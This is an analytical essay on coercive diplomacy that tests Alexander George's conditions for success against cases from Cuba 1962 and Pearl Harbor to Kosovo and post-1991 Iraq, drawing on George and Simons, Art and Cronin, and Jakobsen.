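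The 1994 edition reports that Khrushchev had authorised his commanders in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion, which would have given him a strong reason to avoid one. Soviet orders that became public later show that on 27 October Moscow forbade the use of these weapons without its approval. The order suggests that Soviet leaders were worried about losing control, but it removes part of the 1994 edition's explanation for Khrushchev's fear of escalation.

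A simpler explanation for the outcome is that the United States was stronger. It had many more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States, and it could easily deploy superior conventional forces around Cuba. If Khrushchev retreated because he would have lost any war, the difference in motivation hardly matters. Cuba alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both the military balance and the balance of motivation favoured Kennedy.

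Military superiority seems insufficient as a general explanation in light of the other two crises. The United States had an even greater military advantage over North Vietnam in 1965 and still failed. In Laos it got its ceasefire although its conventional forces were stretched and Kennedy was reluctant to fight a land war. Laos is an imperfect test, since Kennedy also had nuclear superiority in 1961, and the other side had to consider how far a war might spread.

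Military strength and motivation can also reinforce each other. American superiority reduced the losses the United States could expect from using force, which may have been one reason Khrushchev believed Kennedy's threat. But Kennedy did not act as if superiority were enough. He delayed an ultimatum for as long as he could, and when he gave one, he also agreed to remove missiles from an ally's territory.

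### North Vietnam, early 1965

By the winter of 1964–65 the South Vietnamese government was close to defeat. Johnson had bombed North Vietnam in August 1964 after naval clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin. He then did not respond to two large Viet Cong attacks on Americans, at the Bien Hoa air base in October and at officers' quarters in Saigon in December. Simons argues that this inconsistency damaged Johnson's reputation for resolve just before he needed it. When the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku in early February 1965, Johnson ordered new air strikes on the North, and these grew into an attempt at coercion.

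The United States officially demanded that Hanoi stop helping the Viet Cong. But Johnson also meant the bombing raids to reassure South Vietnam and other Asian allies, impress the American public, and warn China and the Soviet Union. So many purposes made it hard for Hanoi to know what would stop the bombing. Because the administration was also increasing its own involvement in the South, North Vietnamese leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted them to stand aside while it helped Saigon destroy the Viet Cong.

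Johnson wanted to avoid defeat because he worried about the credibility of American commitments elsewhere and the political damage from giving up an aim inherited from Kennedy. Yet the concession he demanded from Hanoi, an end to its aid to the Viet Cong, would have been worth less to him than the removal of the missiles from Cuba was to Kennedy. According to George and colleagues, the administration exaggerated the importance of this aid. Without it the Viet Cong would have been easier to fight, but South Vietnam would still have needed many more American troops. For Hanoi, the unification of the country was at stake, and its leaders believed they were about to achieve it.

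The raids hit mainly scattered military targets. Johnson only hinted that he might extend them to North Vietnam's new industries, and he had good reasons to avoid an ultimatum. If Hanoi rejected one, he would have to either show that he had been bluffing or order an all-out air attack, which might bring in China or the Soviet Union. He also doubted that he had enough public support for a larger war.

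As a result, Hanoi had little reason to think Johnson was prepared to persevere. Encouraged by China, its leaders apparently concluded that he was bombing mainly to improve his bargaining position. They also believed they could eventually win even if American forces joined the fighting in the South. They therefore expected less harm from escalation than Washington supposed they did.

In early April Johnson raised the pressure by bombing bridges and other facilities that his advisers thought Hanoi valued highly. On 7 April, in a speech at Johns Hopkins University, he added an inducement, offering talks without conditions and a programme of economic development for Southeast Asia that could include North Vietnam. He said privately that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, would be unable to resist. But the offer was vague, and to Hanoi it must have looked like a public bribe for deserting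 the Viet Cong. After two months of bombing, accepting it would also have been more humiliating than before.

Hanoi and Moscow rejected the American terms within days. Johnson did not respond with the sharp escalation he had hinted at. The bombing became a long campaign to wear North Vietnam down, and in July he announced a large commitment of ground troops.

Critics, including some military officers, argued at the time that the bombing had failed because it was too slow and too weak. George replied that a stronger form of coercion was never realistic because most of the conditions for it were missing. Later American attacks on power plants and fuel depots support his view, since they did not make Hanoi give up the South. But Johnson escalated gradually, so the later attacks do not show how Hanoi would have reacted to sudden, heavy bombing early in 1965.

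On its own, the case is also a poor test of the role of motivation, because the vague demand, limited threat, lack of a deadline and unattractive inducement could each have caused the failure.

### What changed for Hanoi between 1961 and 1965

Comparing North Vietnam's decisions in 1961 and 1965 avoids part of this problem. It is the closest the 1971 study comes to holding the opponent constant while its motivation changes. The table shows what else differed between the two crises.

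| | Laos, spring 1961 | Vietnam, early 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| What Hanoi had to accept | a halt to the fighting in Laos | the loss of a likely victory in South Vietnam |
| American military action | troop movements and about 300 advisers in uniform | air strikes on North Vietnam |
| Threatened next step | intervention in Laos | heavier bombing, which Johnson only hinted at |
| Inducement | a neutral Laos and a smaller American role there | unconditional talks and regional development aid |
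| Soviet Union | wanted a settlement and urged its allies to accept one | strengthening its ties with Hanoi |
| China | in economic crisis | recovering, and encouraging Hanoi to resist |

North Vietnam accepted a ceasefire in Laos in 1961, when the United States had done little more than move troops and put advisers in uniform, but refused to comply in 1965, while American aircraft were bombing its territory. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the amount of force decided the outcome. Hanoi's strong commitment to unification can explain both decisions, since the ceasefire protected that goal and compliance in 1965 would have meant abandoning it.

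This is better evidence than the failure in Vietnam alone, but the differences in the table allow other explanations. The threat of intervention in 1961 may have been more believable than the hint of heavier bombing in 1965. Hanoi also had more support from its allies in 1965. Khrushchev, who had wanted to avoid a confrontation in Southeast Asia, fell from power in October 1964, and his successors took a greater interest in the region.

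Soviet behaviour changed partly because of what the United States demanded. In 1961 Soviet diplomats could tell Hanoi and the Pathet Lao that they would keep most of what they had won, but the diplomats could not say the same of Johnson's terms in 1965. On 23 February the Soviet government publicly supported negotiations over Vietnam, but Washington still insisted on its ambitious aims, and by 19 March Moscow had made clear that it would not press Hanoi to compromise. A modest demand can thus also give the target's allies a reason to recommend acceptance. But the recovery of the Chinese economy and the fall of Khrushchev would have strengthened Hanoi's position whatever Johnson had demanded.

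The government in Hanoi had also changed somewhat. Le Duan, the Communist Party's first secretary, favoured rapid escalation of the war in the South, and since 1961 he had gained power at the expense of more cautious leaders, including Ho. This shift could have made Hanoi more willing to take risks, even for the same goal.

The evidence about Hanoi's thinking in 1961 is also thin. Hall had to rely largely on what American officials believed North Vietnam would risk, and his only detailed source for those beliefs was an account by Roger Hilsman, one of the officials involved.

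## Pearl Harbor, Nicaragua and Kuwait, and what seven cases show together

The cases that the 1994 edition added are a better test of George's conditions than the three crises he had drawn them from, because they involve very different opponents and, in Japan's case, a crisis twenty years earlier.

### Japan, 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied itself with Germany and Italy in September 1940. In July 1941 its troops occupied southern Indochina, from which they could attack British Malaya and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permits to buy anything there. Oil was the most important of these purchases. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported 90 per cent of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those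 imports came from the United States.

Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing because he expected a complete embargo to drive Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies. He compared the permits to a noose that he would jerk now and then. But Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, refused every Japanese application. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. When Roosevelt discovered in August that the oil had stopped, he let the embargo stand.

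George and Simons treat the embargo as a tacit ultimatum, whose deadline Japan's leaders could work out from their oil stocks. On 6 September the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, warned a conference before the Emperor that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. Japan's leaders also hurried because the naval balance was shifting against them. Japan had 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage in late 1941, and its planners expected the figure to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. If war was coming anyway, Japan would therefore do better to fight at once.

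To get its oil back, Japan would have had to give up most of what it had conquered since 1937. Secretary of State Cordell Hull presented the American terms on 26 November. The U.S. State Department's *Document Handed by the Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Nomura)* (1941) called for Japan to withdraw all its military, naval, air and police forces from China and Indochina. In return, the United States would unfreeze Japanese funds, negotiate a trade agreement and help to stabilise the yen. George and Simons describe this inducement as modest, and a good part of it would have restored trade that Washington had just cut off.

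Japan's leaders thought that complying would mean giving up even more than the document required. Yoshimichi Hara, president of the Emperor's Privy Council, said that giving in would wipe out Japan's gains from its earlier wars against China and Russia and in Manchuria, which it had seized in 1931. Record points out that a Japan still dependent on American oil would have had no protection against further demands, perhaps for Korea or Formosa. An earlier American draft would have removed some of this fear. The annex to the U.S. State Department's *Draft of Proposed "Modus Vivendi" With Japan*, dated 22 November, excluded Manchuria from the withdrawal and left its future to talks between China and Japan. The document that Hull delivered four days later did not mention Manchuria.

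In the formula used earlier, the target either complies or refuses and suffers the punishment. Japan could also seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. Its leaders expected this to bring the United States into the war, so they decided to attack the American fleet at Pearl Harbor first. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, argued that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and that fighting was the more honourable choice.

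Acheson had reasoned that no sensible Japanese leader would attack the United States, because Japan was bound to lose. Many Japanese leaders agreed about the odds. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan's leaders went to war because they judged the alternative to be worse. They were counting on an asymmetry of motivation in Japan's favour, hoping that a costly campaign across the Pacific would exhaust the Americans' will to continue.

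Japan's leaders had read American interests in China reasonably. Record writes that the Roosevelt administration was never prepared to go to war over China. It cared far more about keeping Japan out of South-East Asia, whose raw materials and sea lanes Britain needed. The administration meant the embargo both to deter Japan from advancing south and to force it to retreat from China, and the second aim meant Japan would have to give up much more to comply. But Japan's leaders misjudged how Americans would react to being attacked.

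The draft *modus vivendi*, a three-month arrangement, offered a smaller demand. Japan would have left southern Indochina and kept no more than 25,000 troops in the north, and both countries would have unfrozen each other's assets. The draft did not require Japan to leave China. Japan had proposed a temporary deal on 20 November. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941) records that Saburo Kurusu, the envoy who accompanied the ambassador, asked Hull whether the document of 26 November was the reply to that proposal.

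Hull never presented the American draft. In *Pearl Harbor*, Vasquez and Owsiak (2025) conclude that China's leader Chiang Kai-shek and Winston Churchill vetoed it. George and Simons wonder how Japan's civilian leaders would have reacted to such assurances, which remains unclear. Roosevelt liked the proposal because it would give the United States more time to prepare, so even an agreement might only have postponed the war.

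Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt was trying to coerce Japan. George and Simons follow Scott Sagan's chapter on Japan in blaming a mid-level official for turning a useful bargaining lever into a harsh punishment. Lehmann (2009) concludes that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of American policy since the First World War. Vasquez and Owsiak go further and argue that Roosevelt knew about the total embargo and wanted war. If they are right, Pearl Harbor hardly belongs in a comparison of attempts at coercive diplomacy, because Roosevelt was not trying to persuade Japan to comply.

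Record's evidence suggests the opposite. Roosevelt and his military chiefs considered Germany the greater danger and wanted to avoid a showdown in the Pacific, although Record finds it unclear why Roosevelt did not restore Japan's oil supply. George and Simons also allow, in a note, that Japanese ambitions and expanding American interests may have made war inevitable, in which case the embargo affected only its timing and circumstances.

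### Nicaragua in the 1980s

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, had governed Nicaragua since 1979. The Reagan administration pressured them mainly by supporting the contras, rebels who were trying to weaken their hold on the country. It first justified this policy as a way to stop the Sandinistas from helping the guerrillas in neighbouring El Salvador, but its aims drifted towards removing the Sandinistas from power. In his chapter on Nicaragua, Jentleson found that Reagan never set and enforced a clear policy. His officials fought among themselves over what they wanted and how to get it, which left little room for productive bargaining.

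The more ambitious aim made compliance very unlikely. George and Simons observe that such terms threaten the target's interests more than the punishment does. In the formula, V is then larger than H, so even a threat the Sandinistas fully believed would not have been enough without a large inducement. Washington offered little or nothing, and it is hard to think of anything that would have compensated a revolutionary government for losing power.

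The threat was also hard to believe. Congress and the American public gave Reagan's policy very weak support and strongly opposed any military intervention, and foreign governments condemned it almost unanimously. But the Sandinistas may have worried about an invasion in the months after American troops landed in Grenada in October 1983. George and Simons think that if Washington had used this moment to offer suitable assurances in 1984, it might have obtained most of what it wanted for regional security, provided it let the Sandinistas stay in power. They believe Reagan had the political freedom to make such a bargain but chose not to because he saw the dispute as a struggle against Communism in which any Sandinista gain was an American loss.

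This missed opportunity is speculative, but it would fit the theory well, since the demand would have become smaller while the threat stayed the same. Central American leaders later worked out a formula for ending the conflict, and the Sandinistas accepted it and lost an election in 1990. George and Simons think that fear of American force played at most a minor part in their acceptance. American policy did help bring about the settlement, though probably by accident, because it gave the neighbouring governments a reason to mediate. George and Simons therefore call the result ambiguous.

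### Kuwait, 1990–91

Iraq overran Kuwait in August 1990, and President George H. W. Bush demanded that it leave. He turned to coercive diplomacy partly because he at first lacked the forces and the political support for a war. His position was strong in many respects. The demand was clear, he had solid support at home, and the Soviet Union, which had long backed Iraq, joined the coalition against it. Without a Soviet veto to fear, the United States could use UN authority to recruit allies, first for sanctions and then for a military force.

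But Bush was asking Iraq to undo an occupation it had already completed, which George and Simons consider extremely difficult to achieve by threats. He also offered Saddam Hussein little or nothing for withdrawing. U.S. officials may have believed that any reward would encourage aggression, but without one they had to rely almost entirely on the threat.

The coalition began with increasingly severe sanctions and switched in November to an ultimatum backed by the threat of war. Bush made the switch partly because he worried that the coalition would not hold together long enough for sanctions to succeed. He proved willing to fight, but Saddam's doubts about his opponents' staying power were not absurd, since the American government shared some of them.

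Before seeking the ultimatum, a committee of senior officials in Washington studied what had gone wrong with earlier ones. Its main worry was that Saddam would think the threat was a bluff. The date in the ultimatum, 15 January, was originally the point after which the coalition might attack at a time of its own choosing. It became more of a true deadline as officials began to worry that Saddam would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal. Journalists called this the administration's "nightmare scenario", because it could have weakened the pressure on him and let him keep some of his gains.

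Saddam did not withdraw even in part. Some American officials, especially in the State Department, had seen him as a survivor who would look for a compromise once he believed war was coming. George and Simons consider this a misjudgment. They suggest that, besides having doubts about the coalition and probably feeling humiliated, he may have underestimated how badly a ground war would go for Iraq.

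Of the possible reasons for Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait, only his doubts about the coalition mainly concern the coercer's motivation. If he underestimated the war, he expected too little harm from it (H in the formula), and if he felt humiliated, complying would have meant a great loss for him (V). George and Simons stress his doubts about the coalition, but they could not rule out that he would have refused even if sanctions had been given more time to work.

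### The risks of an ultimatum

Japan and Iraq show why governments hesitate to issue ultimatums. The target may treat the threat as a bluff, feel too humiliated to comply, comply only in part, or start the war itself, as Japan did. In the Kuwait crisis, American officials prepared for Saddam to treat the threat as a bluff or withdraw only partially, but humiliation probably contributed more to his refusal than they had expected.

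These risks complicate the idea that urgency favours the coercer. A deadline keeps the target from stalling, but it does not make compliance more attractive. Khrushchev was under great time pressure in October 1962 but had an acceptable way out. Japan's leaders were also under time pressure, but they found the American terms intolerable, so they decided to fight sooner as their oil stocks shrank. On this evidence, urgency helps the coercer only when the target already has some reason to prefer compliance to war.

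### Comparing the seven cases

The table summarises the seven cases as George and Simons describe them and gives the type of demand in each (A to stop, B to undo, C to change the government). The third column includes tacit ultimatums.

| Case | Demand | Ultimatum | Inducement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Type B | yes | modest | failure |
| Laos, 1961–62 | Type A | yes | substantial | success |
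| Cuba, 1962 | Type B | yes | substantial | success |
| Vietnam, 1965 | Type A | no | vague | failure |
| Libya, 1980s | Type A | no | little or none | ambiguous |
| Nicaragua, 1980s | Type C | no | little or none | ambiguous |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | Type B | yes | little or none | failure |

Libya counts as an ambiguous case. Its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, was quiet for several months after American air strikes in 1986, but no one could tell how much influence he had over the terrorist groups he supported or how long the effect of the strikes lasted.

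George and Simons see little connection between the type of demand and the result, because Types A and B each produced one success and at least one failure. But they count Vietnam as Type A, and from Hanoi's side the demand looked more like Type B. If Vietnam is counted as Type B, three of the four Type B attempts failed and no Type A attempt clearly did. The size of the demand then looks more important, as the theory predicts.

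George and Simons again identify eight conditions that favour success, based on the seven cases. They keep seven from the 1971 list, but broaden one to include international as well as domestic support. They add strong leadership and drop usable military options, because some of the newer cases showed that a coercer can also apply non-military pressure. Their summary table has nine rows because it lists domestic and international support separately.

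Clear terms of settlement go further than a clear objective. They specify exactly what will end the crisis, how the two sides will carry out the agreement and how each can check that the other has done so. A target may want this precision as protection against a coercer that later interprets the deal more broadly or makes new demands. Without it, a target can be left uncertain about what it is agreeing to, as Japan was about Manchuria.

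George and Simons single out four of the conditions as particularly significant: the target believes that an asymmetry of motivation favours the coercer, it feels that it must respond urgently, it fears an escalation it could not accept, and the terms of settlement are clear. George had not ranked the last of these among the most important conditions in 1971. Only Laos and Cuba, the two clear successes, had all four. No other case clearly had more than one.

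### How much the comparison can prove

George and Simons draw cautious conclusions from this pattern. They say that no single condition is sufficient for success, and with very few exceptions they avoid calling any condition necessary. The failures support their caution, since Washington had a clear objective in both the Japanese and Kuwaiti cases, and in the Kuwaiti case it also had strong leadership and unusually broad support.

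Some of the judgments behind the pattern are debatable. George and Simons credit Kennedy with an asymmetry of motivation in Laos, although he may only have neutralised the Communists' advantage there. If so, Cuba is the only case with all four conditions. Japan's leaders felt great urgency, and George and Simons describe the embargo as an escalation that Japan found unacceptable, so two of the four conditions may have been present in a case that ended in war. One can reply that fear of escalation helps only while the coercer is still holding the punishment back, and Washington had already imposed the one Japan feared most.

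Even if every judgment is correct, the comparison cannot show which conditions mattered. The successes had all four conditions, and no other case clearly had even two. The seven cases therefore fit any theory in which success requires a particular combination of two or more conditions, and there are eleven such combinations. A theory that required urgency and clear terms but not motivation would fit as well as George's.

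Urgency is also, by definition, present only when the coercer uses some form of ultimatum. Three of the seven cases had no ultimatum, so they could not have met all four conditions. George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, but they admit that they cannot show this, because none of their cases without one was a clear success.

Other explanations fit the results too. Kennedy offered substantial inducements in both Laos and Cuba, and the other five targets received no comparable offer. George and Simons treat inducements as a way to create a favourable asymmetry of motivation rather than as a separate condition, so we cannot tell from the cases whether the target's belief about who cared more had any effect beyond the value of the offer.

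Both successes also involved the same two leaders and came within about eighteen months of each other. Kennedy and Khrushchev hoped for better relations after each crisis, and neither saw the dispute as zero-sum. George and Simons say this is why coercive diplomacy could work. It may work less well between governments that see each other as irreconcilable enemies, even if the coercer is more strongly motivated. Testing this would require successes by other leaders against other opponents, preferably by states other than the United States. Levy's warning about studying only crises in which leaders chose to try the strategy also applies to these seven cases.

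The cases provide evidence about how coercive diplomacy fails. In Japan, Vietnam and Nicaragua, Washington asked for things that the target valued very highly. The records of the Japanese conferences are especially useful because they show leaders weighing compliance against war before they decided. The leaders' statements are evidence of Japan's motivation that does not have to be inferred from its resistance, and they support the claim that a highly motivated target may resist a much stronger coercer.

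George and Simons conclude that skilful diplomacy can exploit favourable conditions but generally cannot make up for their absence. When coercive diplomacy fails, they think the government more likely chose the wrong strategy for the situation than carried it out badly. But the government's own demand is part of that situation. In 1941 Washington could have asked Japan for less, at least for a few months, and in 1984 it could have bargained with the Sandinistas over regional security without trying to remove them. It had less room to reduce its demand over Kuwait, because a smaller one would have left Iraq with part of the country it had invaded.

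## Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq: the record after the Cold War

After the Cold War, the United States and its allies could threaten weaker states without fearing a Soviet response. They did so often, usually over conflicts that posed little danger to them. The coercers had far more military power, but most of their targets had more at stake. The period is therefore a good test of whether a strong enough threat can make up for weak motivation, a question the seven earlier cases left unsettled.

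### Two collections of cases

*The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (Art and Cronin, 2003) contains seven case studies of American attempts at coercive diplomacy: Somalia, Bosnia and Kosovo, Haiti, North Korea's nuclear programme, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, Iraq from 1990 to 1998, and the response to terrorism. Each contributor judged whether coercive diplomacy had succeeded and why, and Robert Art compared the results in a final chapter. Norton (2004), who reviewed the book for the *Naval War College Review*, regretted that the contributors had not used a common format. This makes it harder to tell whether their conclusions differ because the crises differed or because they asked different questions.

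Art and Cronin's view of motivation is close to George's. In passages quoted in Schore's *Hollow Threats* (2015), they write that the coercer is trying to change the target's resolve, which is notoriously difficult to estimate. They add that giving in is hard for the target because it also loses reputation and looks weaker than others had thought. In the chapter on terrorism, Norton reports, Martha Crenshaw concludes that governments cannot coerce extremely dedicated terrorist groups directly, though they may be able to coerce the states that help them.

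Jentleson and Whytock point out in *Who “Won” Libya?* that Art and Cronin also stress the value of inducements. According to Norton, Art ends with six guidelines for governments, four of which come from George. One of the two new ones is that governments should not attempt coercive diplomacy unless they are prepared to go to war if it fails. The other is that "demonstrative denial" (using limited force to show that the target's military plans will not work) is more effective than limited punishment.

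Scholars quote several success rates from this work. Jentleson and Whytock give 32 per cent for George's cases and Art and Cronin's combined. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace, Art put the rate at 20 per cent at a briefing in June 2003, counting only the cases in his own study. Schore reports four successes in Art's 16 cases (some of the seven studies cover several attempts) and two in George's six. Those counts give 25 per cent for Art's cases and 27 per cent for the two sets together, which differ from the other figures. A different verdict on one case would be enough to close either gap, since three successes in 16 make 19 per cent and seven in 22 make 32 per cent.

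Jakobsen's collection of 37 attempts includes European as well as American coercers. He divides most crises into rounds and gives each round its own result. He counts only explicit threats, sanctions and limited force, which excludes the Taiwan Strait crisis. Twenty-one rounds concern military aggression, nine concern weapons of mass destruction and nine concern terrorism. Two rounds with Libya concern both weapons and terrorism, so the total is 37 rather than 39. Jakobsen based his judgments on earlier studies, including George and Simons's and Art and Cronin's, so his collection is not independent of theirs.

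Jakobsen predicts that coercive diplomacy will fail against a highly committed opponent unless the coercer follows what he calls the "ideal policy". It has four parts:

- a credible threat to defeat the opponent, or deny it its objectives, quickly and at little cost
- a deadline for compliance
- credible assurances against future demands
- an inducement for complying

Even this policy can fail, because the target may misjudge the threat or prefer defeat to compliance. By Jakobsen's count, Western governments applied it in six of the 21 rounds over aggression, and all six succeeded at least temporarily. The table gives the results of all 21 rounds, with the six identified from the elements he lists for each.

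| | Lasting success | Temporary success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four elements present | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One or more missing | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The contrast is large, but it does not show that the ideal policy is necessary. Three rounds over aggression succeeded without it, at least for a time. None of the nine rounds over weapons of mass destruction followed it, yet four succeeded temporarily and one, with Libya, had lasting success. Jakobsen's labelling of threats as "weak" or "credible" also raises the problem of circularity again, because a scholar who already knows that the target gave in may find it easier to call the threat credible.

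### Haiti, 1991–94

In 1991 the Haitian army under General Raoul Cédras overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The United States and its partners demanded that the officers step down and let him return. This was a Type C demand, which George considered the hardest kind to obtain. Sanctions failed in 1991–92, and tighter sanctions with a deadline failed between 1993 and April 1994. From May 1994 the United States added inducements, assurances and a credible threat of invasion, and in September Cédras gave way without a fight.

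The officers probably cared more about the outcome than the Americans did, because they stood to lose power and perhaps their lives, while the United States had no vital interest at stake. Nothing suggests that they valued power less in 1994 than in 1991, but by then they could no longer expect to keep it by refusing to leave. Jakobsen attributes the success to Washington's ability to confront them with certain defeat while offering them a comfortable exile.

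The earlier formula leaves out the chance that a target that refuses will lose the disputed item anyway, as it would after a successful invasion. If q is that chance, the target complies when

V(1 − q) < (p − a)H + B

The earlier target with V = 95 would refuse even if punishment were certain. But if the coercer threatens an invasion that would be sure to succeed, and the target thinks it is 60 per cent likely to happen, then p and q are both 0.6. With H = 100, a = 0.1 and B = 0 as before, the left-hand side falls to 38 and the right-hand side is 50, so the target complies. A target with V = 200 would still refuse, because its left-hand side would be 80. It would comply if it thought the invasion was 90 per cent likely, because the left-hand side would then be 20 and the right-hand side 80.

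The more certain a target is that it will lose anyway, the less its motivation helps it resist coercion. The first part of Jakobsen's ideal policy rests on this logic, which may also explain why Art found denial more effective than punishment. The logic assumes that losing something by force is no better than giving it up. Some leaders disagree, as Admiral Nagano did in 1941 when he preferred ruin in battle to ruin by submission.

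Haiti's army was so weak that the United States could expect few losses and almost certain success if it used force, so even a modest American stake could make the threat believable. On this reading, coercion worked in Haiti even though the target was more motivated.

Jentleson and Whytock do not accept that coercive diplomacy worked in Haiti. They argue that it took the deployment of a full-scale American intervention force to remove the officers. In Norton's account, former president Jimmy Carter, General Colin Powell and Senator Sam Nunn negotiated with Cédras face to face, but he gave in only after confirmation that the invasion force was on its way. Norton asks whether this was a last-minute success for coercive diplomacy or one of the shortest and least bloody combats on record. Jakobsen calls it a "cheap" success, meaning one that required no force, because Cédras decided while he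 could still have resisted.

The classification of Haiti affects the theory as well as the success rate. Art and Cronin used the case to question whether a change of regime is harder to obtain than a change of policy. If Haiti was an invasion that happened to meet no resistance, it is not evidence on that point and does not weaken George's expectation about Type C demands.

### Bosnia, 1992–95

Western governments made seven attempts between June 1992 and September 1995 to restrain the Bosnian Serb army and Serbia, which supported it. The Bosnian Serbs were fighting for territory, while the Western governments were reluctant to risk their soldiers in a war that did not threaten their own countries. Jakobsen treats Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs as one adversary, although Serbia may have cared less about some of the territory than the army that held it did.

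Until 1994, the more the West demanded of the Serbs, the less it tended to achieve. In June 1992 weak threats and sanctions persuaded the Serbs to stop shelling Sarajevo airport for a while. Western governments demanded an end to all Serb aggression that autumn and again in April 1993, when they also demanded that the Serbs sign a peace plan. Both attempts failed. In August 1993 they demanded only that Serb forces leave the positions overlooking Sarajevo, but Jakobsen counts this as a failure because he thinks the West appeased the Serbs instead of coercing them.

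The threats became more believable in February 1994, after a bomb hit a market in Sarajevo. In *Ethnic Conflict and Third-Party Intervention*, Harvey cites the attack as increasing American support for retaliation. NATO threatened air strikes and set a deadline, and the Serbs temporarily withdrew their heavy weapons from around the city. In April, limited force and a threat of escalation brought another temporary success at Gorazde.

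Earlier that April, the Serbs had attacked French peacekeepers. American aircraft prepared to retaliate, but air strikes needed approval from both the United Nations and NATO. The French commander's request went to the UN commander in Bosnia, then to the UN commander for the whole of Yugoslavia. It took two hours to reach Yasushi Akashi, the UN secretary-general's special representative, and the aircraft could not respond in time. According to Harvey, Serb leaders began to doubt that the two organisations could coordinate their air power. The threat of air strikes became less credible, even though NATO had as many aircraft as before.

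In August and September 1995 NATO bombed Bosnian Serb positions and demanded that the Serbs stop their attacks, cease military activities and withdraw their heavy weapons. This time they complied, and Jakobsen counts this as a lasting success. The demands were broad, so a smaller demand cannot explain the change. But the coercers had more at stake than in 1992. Harvey argues that American and European resolve to protect NATO's reputation grew as their failures mounted.

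The military situation had also changed, as a Croatian ground offensive coincided with the air campaign. Norton criticises Art and Cronin's book for saying too little about the offensive's effects. If the Serbs were going to lose territory whatever they told NATO, they had less reason to refuse its demands, as in the Haitian example. NATO also offered inducements and assurances. Because these changes happened together, we cannot tell from this case how much each one contributed. But the explanations based on Western motivation and on the military threat are largely compatible, since concern for NATO's reputation gave its members a reason to carry out the threat.

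### Kosovo, 1998–99

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a mainly Albanian population, so for the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, the dispute concerned his own country's territory. NATO governments wanted to stop the violence against the Albanians, but their own territory was not in danger. In 1998 and 1999 they made four attempts at coercive diplomacy, which Jakobsen records as follows.

| Period | Main demands | Military pressure | Inducements and assurances | Result |
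|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | end violence, start talks, withdraw forces | weak threats | yes | failure |
| September–October 1998 | end violence, withdraw some forces, accept observers | credible threats | yes | temporary success |
| February–March 1999 | withdraw from Kosovo, give NATO access throughout Serbia, accept an independence referendum | credible threats | no | failure |
| March–June 1999 | end violence, withdraw from Kosovo, accept a peace plan | bombing | yes | costly lasting success |

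The two middle rounds, in October 1998 and March 1999, make the most useful comparison because Jakobsen considers the military threat credible in both. A more credible threat therefore cannot explain why Milosevic complied in October and refused in March. By March the demand had grown considerably and the inducements and assurances had disappeared, and each change gave him more reason to refuse. The effect of the larger demand is consistent with George's theory, and the effect of the missing inducements and assurances is consistent with Jakobsen's ideal policy, which calls for both. Jakobsen thinks Milosevic probably also refused partly because he expected to split the coalition.

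Western governments presented their demands at Rambouillet, near Paris, in early 1999. These included a right of access for NATO troops throughout Serbia, so Milosevic had to consider more than the loss of Kosovo. The draft agreement called for an international meeting after three years to decide how to settle Kosovo's status, taking into account the will of its people, which was vaguer than a promise of a referendum on independence.

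The terms that ended the war in June 1999 were easier for Milosevic to accept on both points. NATO-led troops entered Kosovo but had no right to move through the rest of Serbia. UN Security Council Resolution 1244 reaffirmed Yugoslavia's sovereignty and put Kosovo under UN administration, with no fixed timetable for deciding its status. Milosevic still had to pull his forces out of Kosovo, which had been the central demand.

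By then NATO had bombed Serbia for eleven weeks and had begun to raise the possibility of a ground invasion, which Clinton had earlier ruled out. So Milosevic faced both a greater threat and a smaller demand. The bombing may have been necessary, since he had refused to leave Kosovo before it began. But the outcome doesn't show whether he would have accepted the Rambouillet terms under the same bombing, or the June terms under the threat alone. NATO's motivation probably rose too, since Harvey's argument about reputation in Bosnia would apply more strongly to an alliance that had openly committed itself to an air war.

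Kosovo is the clearest example of how a judgement about whether coercive diplomacy succeeded can depend on how it is defined. Jakobsen calls the bombing limited force because Serbia could still organise resistance when Milosevic complied, which makes the last round a success. The chapter on Bosnia and Kosovo in Art and Cronin's book classifies the campaign as a war, and therefore as a failure of coercive diplomacy. Norton disagrees with the book because NATO chose some targets for their psychological effect, imposed strict limits on its pilots and only later threatened a ground campaign. He thinks the whole campaign could be seen as a gradual turning of the screw.

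### Iraq, 1991–2003

The ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War required Iraq to let UN inspectors find and destroy its weapons of mass destruction. American, British and French aircraft enforced no-fly zones over parts of the country. In his chapter on Iraq in Art and Cronin's book, Jon Alterman concludes that for most of the following decade the United States was far less motivated to escalate than Iraq was. Saddam Hussein's hold on power depended partly on appearing invincible, so giving in to foreigners could endanger him at home, and this mattered more to him than air strikes on military buildings.

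The United States and its allies won some individual confrontations. In September 1991 Iraqi forces held inspectors who had found documents about a secret nuclear programme in a car park for four days, and released them after the Security Council threatened to use force. In October 1994 Iraq massed some 50,000 troops near Kuwait and withdrew them after the United States rushed forces to the region. Alterman considers this perhaps the best example of success against Iraq, though it was partly deterrence because Iraq had not yet attacked. In both confrontations the demand was specific and Iraq could meet it without giving up much.

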